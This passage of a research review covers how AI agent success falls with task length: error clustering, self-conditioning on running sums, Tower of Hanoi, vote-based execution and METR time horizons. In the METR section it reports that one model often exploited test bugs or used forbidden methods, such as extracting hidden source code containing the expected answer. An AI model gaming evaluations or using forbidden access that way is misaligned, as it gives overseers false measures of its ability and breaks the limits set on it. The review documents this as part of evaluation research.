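| The agent's own earlier edits | 36.5% | 5% | 17.0% |

When agents started from correct earlier fixes, multiplying their success rates on individual bugs predicted the average chain completion rate almost exactly. When they inherited their own edits, they fixed far fewer bugs but completed nearly as many chains. One failure is enough to fail a chain, so if a bad edit ruins several later fixes, the extra failures lower the average per bug without failing another chain. In one case, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug it was fixing. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

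This affects which success rate to multiply. The 58.9% is the agents' success rate when all earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying it predicts that agents will complete 20% of chains, close to the 17.0% that they completed on their own edits. The 36.5% includes the effects of earlier failures, so multiplying it counts the same failures several times. Peng and colleagues define their stage rates like the 58.9%, as the chance of passing a stage when the earlier ones are complete.

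The exact match in the averages is partly luck. With the simplest form of context management, GPT-5.5 fixed 69.1% of bugs when starting from correct code, which predicts that it would complete 33% of chains, but it completed 26.0%. The way Jin and colleagues chose the chains may also have contributed to the match. They kept only those in which another model had fixed more than half the bugs, which removes chains with many failures and probably spreads the remaining failures more evenly.

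Data on individual steps also show that errors cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software figures stayed constant through a long run, average step accuracy would settle at about 95.2%. Treating steps as independent would then put the chance of 20 correct steps in a row at 0.952^20, or 37%, but the chance would be 0.97^20, or 54%, because errors are less likely after correct steps.

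At least some of the bunching of errors arises during the run rather than from differences in task difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes repeated runs of a tool-use test in which errors still bunched together with the model and task held fixed. After an agent made a call outside the usual sequence, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the sequence too.

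*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that correlated errors should make success fall faster than multiplying step accuracies predicts, because correlation makes the number of errors vary more between runs. But for a fixed average step accuracy, greater variation usually means more runs with no errors, as in the earlier flight-booking example.

Accuracy on long tasks can still fall below the formula's prediction if each step is harder when it is part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with two open models. In each of four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The longer tasks also had longer lists of data in the prompt, which accounted for the largest part of the effect. Predictions for a long task may therefore be too high if they are based on accuracy measured on a short one.

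### Lengthening tasks in four settings

An earlier study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026), found much steeper declines. It tested agents on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. Its benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in two ways. For operating systems and databases, it adds necessary steps to a task, such as permission checks or filters. For websites and the robot, it combines separate tasks into one, such as finding out what customers think of a brush and then looking up the cost of two orders.

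In all four settings, success dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which varied by setting. The robot results are easiest to compare with the formula. The agent had to move colored cubes, and the published percentages are consistent with nine tasks attempted three times at each length. The last column assumes that each level adds one subtask as hard as the first.

| Level | GPT-5 variants | Claude 4 | Prediction for GPT-5 variants |
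|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% | – |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% | 86% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% | 79% |
| Fourth | 7.4% | 3.7% | 74% |

Even if the fourth level had eight subtasks instead of four, the formula would give 54%, so ordinary compounding can't explain the fall to 7.4%. Clustered errors can't explain it either, since they would normally raise the success rate above the formula's prediction. The longer jobs must have been harder in some other way.

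In one of the failed runs, the agent picked up a cube and then tried to pick up another with the same hand, without putting the first one down. A test with a single cube can't reveal this mistake. The agent also had to write its whole plan before the robot moved, so it couldn't notice and correct a problem the way an agent working with an API can.

In the web and operating-system settings, the choice of tasks may also have made accuracy fall more steeply. Wang and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed in a baseline run. Some of those passes were probably lucky, so the model would do worse on the same tasks when they were repeated inside longer jobs.

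To find out why agents failed, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge sort 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. These were planning badly, misunderstanding the instruction, mishandling the environment, making false assumptions, forgetting an earlier constraint, running out of memory, and accumulating errors from earlier steps.

Planning errors were the most common category in every setting, from 36.7% of failures on operating systems to 94.9% with the robot. The judge chose error accumulation for only 0.1% of the operating-system failures, about one run, and for none in the other settings. This seems at odds with the paper's introduction, which attributes failure on long tasks to small error rates that compound from step to step.

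However, the labels can't settle the matter. The labeling rule favors the cause nearest to the point where the run went wrong, so a bad plan that spoils ten later steps counts as a planning error. Compounding, as the formula defines it, also can't be identified from a failed run, because it only means that a longer task has more chances for an ordinary mistake, which could fall into any of the categories. Wang and colleagues checked the judge against a person on only 40 runs and found good agreement. They describe the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but an appendix attributes the same results to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

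To tell compounding from clustering, Wang and colleagues would have needed success rates for the added subtasks when tested alone and a record of which subtasks failed together in the longer jobs. Peng and colleagues looked for this kind of comparison in nine studies, including HORIZON and ChainSWE. None of the studies had completed all four steps under a plan fixed in advance: measuring the stages separately, combining the results into a prediction, testing the whole task, and changing one factor at a time to explain the difference.

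## Running sums and Tower of Hanoi: errors when the plan is already known

In HORIZON, the benchmark that lengthened tasks in four settings, an AI judge attributed most failures to bad planning. One way to find out how much planning matters is to tell the model exactly what to do at each step. Sinha and colleagues did this in September 2025 with a task that requires only looking up numbers and adding them. Models that were almost always right on the first step still made errors within a few dozen steps.

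### A running total

The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total falls to −39. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), the task tests only execution, which means carrying out steps that somebody else has chosen.

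In the main experiment, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer with only the running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were near-perfect on the first turn. The share of runs with no mistakes then fell quickly, and even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, it was below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that share would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Falling to 50% by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn or less. Measured accuracy per turn did decline as the runs went on.

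Models stayed near-perfect over many turns when they only had to look up words or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given each number and had to add it to their own last total. It fell fastest when they had to both look up the number and keep the total.

### Planted mistakes at turn 100

Accuracy could fall during a run for two reasons. The conversation gets longer, and models tend to do worse on longer inputs. It also accumulates the model's own wrong answers, and a model trained to continue text in the way the text began may produce more of them. Both happen together in an ordinary run.

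To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every planted answer is correct, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the further drop comes from the wrong answers, since the length is the same.

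Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with a fully correct history, and it fell further with each increase in planted errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Their scoring doesn't count an inherited error against a later turn, so the further drop means that the planted errors made the model worse at the next addition.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling errors in their history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were near-perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as more errors were planted. This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps only when the history is correct.

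Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Developers train this mode with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn more independently. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more.

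Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their working, without special training, still self-conditioned. Telling them to check the previous total helped in early turns but used up their context sooner, and the thinking Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only the last few turns did help, but this works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is seldom true of an office job.

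Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent tests, using runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household test ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. In one such failure, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are loose, since an agent can also get stuck in a loop because it has found no better approach.

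### Newer models, and errors outside the conversation

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a follow-up study, examined what fails in long runs. It gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and say whether it had seen the record's code before. The counter was correct in all 8,000 steps on each of two computers. The chance of a first error in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

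When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions showed no clear change. In another test, Serval altered one of the model's past answers so that its counter was ten too high, and the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model corrected its counter within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

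A model that continues from a wrong counter is still adding one correctly each time, so the running-sum study's scoring rule would count each of those steps as correct. Mistakes can therefore spread through a run in two ways. A wrong value can carry forward without any new error, or earlier errors can make new ones more likely. The planted-history test isolates the second, but a wrong total harms the user in either case.

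The evidence from 2026 frontier models comes from a different kind of test, in which the mistake also exists outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce studied GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, using tools to find the right entry for each square. The researchers edited the history of 319 runs in which an agent had just entered a wrong value, then let one of the two models continue. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrongly filled squares that end up correct.

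| History shown to the model | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Original, including the mistake | 50% |
| Rewritten to show the correct entry, with the wrong value still in the grid | 44% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten history contains the right answer, but the models did worse with it than with no edit. They may have assumed the square was finished and left it alone. The truthful note also differed from the rewritten entry in position and apparent author, so truthfulness may not explain the whole gap.

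A second experiment supports the same conclusion. After an agent made a change in a simulated app's database, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether the confirmation message reported success or failure, and whether the database actually contained the change. When the change was present, the agent completed 49% of tasks after a success message and 38% after a failure message. When the change was absent, it completed 28% after a success message and 45% after a failure message.

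In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the text corrects the error. An agent's mistake may also be in a spreadsheet or a customer's account, where correcting the transcript doesn't fix it. Neither experiment measured whether past errors make GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 more likely to make new ones, so they don't show whether self-conditioning persists in newer models.

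### From small gains in accuracy to long tasks

The length formula from the independent-step model is the basis for the argument by Sinha and colleagues that short tests can hide progress on long tasks. When accuracy is already high, a small improvement in p lengthens the task that a model completes half the time by about

0.69 / (1 − p)² × the improvement.

Raising step accuracy from 99.0% to 99.1% therefore adds about eight steps, from 69 to 77. Raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347 steps, from 346 to 693. A short test would show the same gain of 0.1 percentage points in both cases.

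The argument depends on the independent-step model's assumptions, which some tasks nearly meet. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of long addition, some models' chance of getting the whole answer right matched (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of carries of one error-prone type. But the running-sum experiment breaks the assumption of constant accuracy. Most of the models were near-perfect on the first turn, yet their 50% lengths differed greatly, and larger models had longer ones. This supports the claim that short tests can hide progress, but it also means developers can't predict a model's 50% length from its first-step accuracy.

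Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. The table shows results for four models that reason before answering. The last column is calculated from the independent-step model, not measured.

| Model | Words summed at 80% success | Implied accuracy per word |
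|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The implied accuracies of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 points, but GPT-5's list is 18 times as long. Each model had only 20 to 50 runs, so the small gap between Claude and Grok could be due to chance, but GPT-5's lead is too large for that.

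Adding 2,176 numbers in one turn is also easier than taking 2,176 steps that each depend on the last, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, but reasoning again helped substantially.

### Apple's Tower of Hanoi result

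The running-sum study was partly a response to a dispute that had begun three months earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

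The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out the whole list of Tower of Hanoi moves in one response. Claude was near-perfect with five disks. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Including a step-by-step algorithm in the prompt didn't improve it. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limit.

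A constant error rate per move can't explain such a steep drop. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, a model that solves five disks 95% of the time would solve eight about 66% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks only 18% of the time, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. The first 31 moves of that solution only shift the top five disks to another peg, the same task as the five-disk puzzle. Claude once made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

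Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are limited in exact computation and don't develop general problem-solving skills. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the Tower of Hanoi test confused reasoning with writing out a long list of moves. It also pointed out that each move takes almost no thought, however many the puzzle requires. In a preliminary trial, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were very accurate at writing a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks.

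In a revised version, Apple answered that the failures happened well within the models' length limits and that the first mistakes came early. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Apple removed the randomness from its output. Apple also rejected letting models answer with programs, because standard solutions probably appear in the training data and a model can reproduce one without being able to follow it. But it dropped towers of more than 12 disks and limited the study's River Crossing puzzle to fewer than six pairs of people.

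The two sides disagree less about Tower of Hanoi than their papers' titles suggest. The program shows that models know the method, but they still fail when given the algorithm because they can't follow it for long in one response. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as a failure of execution. Whether reliable execution is part of reasoning depends largely on how reasoning is defined.

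Later tests of single moves support their reading. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave models one Tower of Hanoi position at a time and found that the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Of the models they tested, o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, although its accuracy had collapsed in Apple's study. Individual moves are therefore not much harder in a tall tower than in a short one, and the difficulty comes from producing them all in one long response.

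In the River Crossing puzzle, groups of people have to cross by boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. The version with three pairs takes only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four, so length can't be the main cause of the failure. Apple suggests that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. They may also have failed to plan under the rules.

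### A million moves, each decided by vote

Meyerson and colleagues, who work mainly at the technology company Cognizant, went on to solve a 20-disk tower with a system called MAKER, which made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

Amazon recommended dividing workflows into small commands for Nova Act, and MAKER takes this about as far as possible by using a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the current position, the previous move and a fixed rule. If the previous move wasn't of the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns the move and the new position, which go into the next call. Each call sees only the last move and position from earlier answers, so old mistakes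 can't accumulate in the context.

Fresh calls still make errors, though, and at 99% accuracy per move, a million moves would contain about 10,000 of them. MAKER therefore asks for several answers to each move and accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. To estimate how well this works, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If p is the chance that one vote is right, the chance that the right answer wins is

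P(right move) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The formula comes from pairing each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with the sequence in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, so the first sequence in each pair is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. At p = 0.99, the odds in favor of the right answer are 99 to 1 for a single vote and 99^k to 1 when a lead of k is required.

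For a task of s moves, the chance that every vote picks the right one is

P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s).

The table works this out for 1,048,575 moves at p = 0.99.

| Lead required | Odds that a vote picks the right move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | about 0% |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | about 0% |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
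| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

With a lead of three votes, about one error is expected in the whole run, so the chance of success is only 34%. A lead of four makes errors 99 times rarer and requires about 4.1 votes per move instead of 3.1. Because each extra vote of lead reduces errors by the same factor, the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At this accuracy, increasing the lead by one vote is enough for a task about 99 times as long.

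In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000, and at exactly that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success. They also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because preliminary tests had shown that such responses were more likely to be wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

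### What voting requires

MAKER was given the strategy, so its success doesn't show whether a model could have found one. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to remove the need for a supplied strategy, using multiplication problems. Agents also proposed ways to split each problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

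The steps also have to be small and their answers easy to compare. In Tower of Hanoi, each position has one right move and one resulting position, so MAKER could count exact matches. Two good replies to a customer would rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether different answers mean the same thing, though it would sometimes be wrong. The system must also be able to collect votes before it acts, because it can't repeat an action like buying a plane ticket just to compare results. Everything relevant must also fit into a short description, as the positions of 20 disks do.

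Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is more likely, extra votes make the result worse. For example, if each vote has a 30% chance of being right and there is only one wrong alternative, requiring a lead of three votes would select the right answer 7% of the time, and requiring a longer lead would select it even less often. One such step is enough to make a long task fail, even if all the others are easy.

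In a check of 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong in two runs, so its errors mostly did not repeat between runs. But one move in the full run took 18 votes to settle. In sample wrong answers, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken disk 14, at the bottom, for the top one. The wrong votes were split between two answers because the model recorded the resulting position in different ways. This split probably helped the right answer win.

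Shared errors are much more damaging in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. Red and blue checkers must swap ends on a strip with one empty space by sliding or jumping forward. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the strategy and tested them with one call per move and a required lead of three, as in MAKER. The table shows the share of puzzles GPT-5.2 solved at low reasoning effort with this method and with one that also looks ahead.

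| Checkers of each color | Moves | Voting on single moves | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 16 checkers of each color but none with 15, a difference that length can't explain. With 15, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time at some positions. It usually chose the right move but miscounted when it wrote out the new position, for instance by adding an extra checker to a long row of identical ones. Numbering the checkers might prevent this, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test it.

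When the votes on a single move disagree, their method, LEAD, asks for the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, then combines the predictions for the disputed move. GPT-5.2 often got a hard move right partway through such a sequence, even if it failed when starting from that position. A little correct history can therefore help, whereas wrong history reduced accuracy on the running sums. With 17 checkers of each color, however, LEAD used about 21 times as many tokens as voting on single moves.

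The hard positions also differed between models, so votes from several models might work better than repeated votes from one.

Voting can also miss errors that arise between steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model calculate MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Voting could remove the occasional arithmetic slips, but most failures occurred because the model directing the calculation mixed up stored values or skipped or repeated a step. Several failed runs made the same jump from step 40 to step 48.

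In the running-sum task, too, majority voting improved Gemma3-12B only slightly. All the votes on a turn came from the same conversation, so they shared any mistakes already in it. MAKER's votes also shared a starting position, but MAKER had already chosen that position by vote.

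## METR's time horizons: success measured against task length

Unlike the moves in a Tower of Hanoi solution, the steps needed to fix a bug or train a classifier can't be counted in advance. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, therefore measures a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's estimates for the best models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to about a working week in November 2026. Horizons at 80% are several times shorter than those at 50%, and estimates for 99% depend almost entirely on which curve the analyst fits to the data.

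### Fitting a curve to timed tasks

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as one hour long. An agent then attempts the task with the same instructions, six times in METR's current procedure, and a program scores each run. If a task has a continuous score, METR converts it to a pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance.

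METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent passes eight of ten 15-minute tasks, five of ten one-hour tasks and two of ten four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then even, then 1 to 4. The odds halve each time the length doubles, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The curve crosses 50% at one hour and 80% at 15 minutes. Real results don't fit a curve this exactly, so METR finds the h and β that best fit all the passes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large group of similar ones.

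The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From one hour to a working week

The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and the longest are research problems rated at eight hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Both the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled about every seven months.

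METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). The table shows how the estimates have grown across both suites. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure comes from METR's report on that model. The two Claude Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR (Cotra, 2026).

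| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The 80% horizons were far shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, while o3 and Claude 4 Opus both had 20.

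In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 had reached about half that, and she called her forecast much too conservative.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

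The models did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon can't describe an agent whose ability varies this much between kinds of work.

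### Where METR's tasks run out

Long before the November update, METR's suite had become too easy to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, Cotra had already described the suite as nearly saturated. It had few very long tasks, and METR more often had to guess how long a person would need for them. When an agent passes nearly everything, the data give little indication of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, which is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is as high as 66 hours.

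The time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of a few long tasks can change the result. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) followed its standard rule and counted such runs as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them leaves several informative long tasks with no data and gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

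The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR uses an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of its 228 tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for errors in these times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

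The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the trend.

The horizon estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

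### Which horizons developers quote

METR's reports on OpenAI's models lead with the 50% horizon, but OpenAI and Google have begun publishing horizons at 80% success for AI work inside their own companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

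The 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into METR-style horizons, at a level where METR had few tasks left. Work inside a company also differs from a test because some requests are vague and a few may be impossible. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when METR grades their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a benchmark horizon overstates what an agent can do in an office, but the factor of 133 is not a reliable estimate of the gap.

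Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a summary written by METR and reviewed by Anthropic. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on the model's strong performance on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told METR.

### Ord's half-life hypothesis

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the original results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human time. This is the independent-step model with minutes in place of steps. The agent's success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

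If the failure rate is λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives t = −ln(p) / λ. The ratio of two horizons for the same agent doesn't depend on λ:

T_p / T_q = ln(p) / ln(q).

The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the same ratio as in the independent-step model. The 90% horizon should be about one seventh as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about one seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth.

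Ord used these ratios to estimate how long users would wait for reliable agents. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. With the 3.6-month doubling time in Faisal's report, the wait would be less than two years.

The ratios from METR's estimates are roughly right but vary considerably. The revised estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

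| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revised March 2026 | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

METR's revision moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio from below the predicted value to above it, so one model's ratio is weak evidence for or against the prediction. The ratios also depend on METR's choice of curve, since both horizons come from the same logistic fit. Errors in the human task times would flatten that curve and make the ratio look too low.

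Ord was cautious about the hypothesis. His exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter per agent instead of two, but he judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison.

Ord also noticed that people didn't follow the curve. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would mean about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the average may combine people of very different ability.

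### A failure rate that falls

Gus Hamilton made the formal comparison, and it changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, k, to the exponential:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k).

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is above 1, the rate rises as a task goes on, and if k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons because λ had shrunk, while k had hardly changed.

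If two agents have the same 50% horizon, one whose failure rate falls as a task goes on will succeed more often on very long tasks than one whose failure rate is constant, but the tasks it can complete with high reliability will be shorter. The table applies three curves, including the logistic curve from the worked example, to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
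|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |
| Logistic | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |

All three curves give the same success rate at one hour, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a twelfth as long as the logistic curve's. In Hamilton's fits to METR's data, the two differed by a factor of about 20. The logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in principle. He concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the 99% horizon is 37 seconds under the Weibull and ten minutes under the constant rate.

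METR's 80% horizons are also in dispute. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are wrong by a factor of about ten. An error that large would matter a great deal to someone deciding which tasks to delegate today, but it matters less for forecasts, because a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the 4.3-month doubling time in the same analysis.

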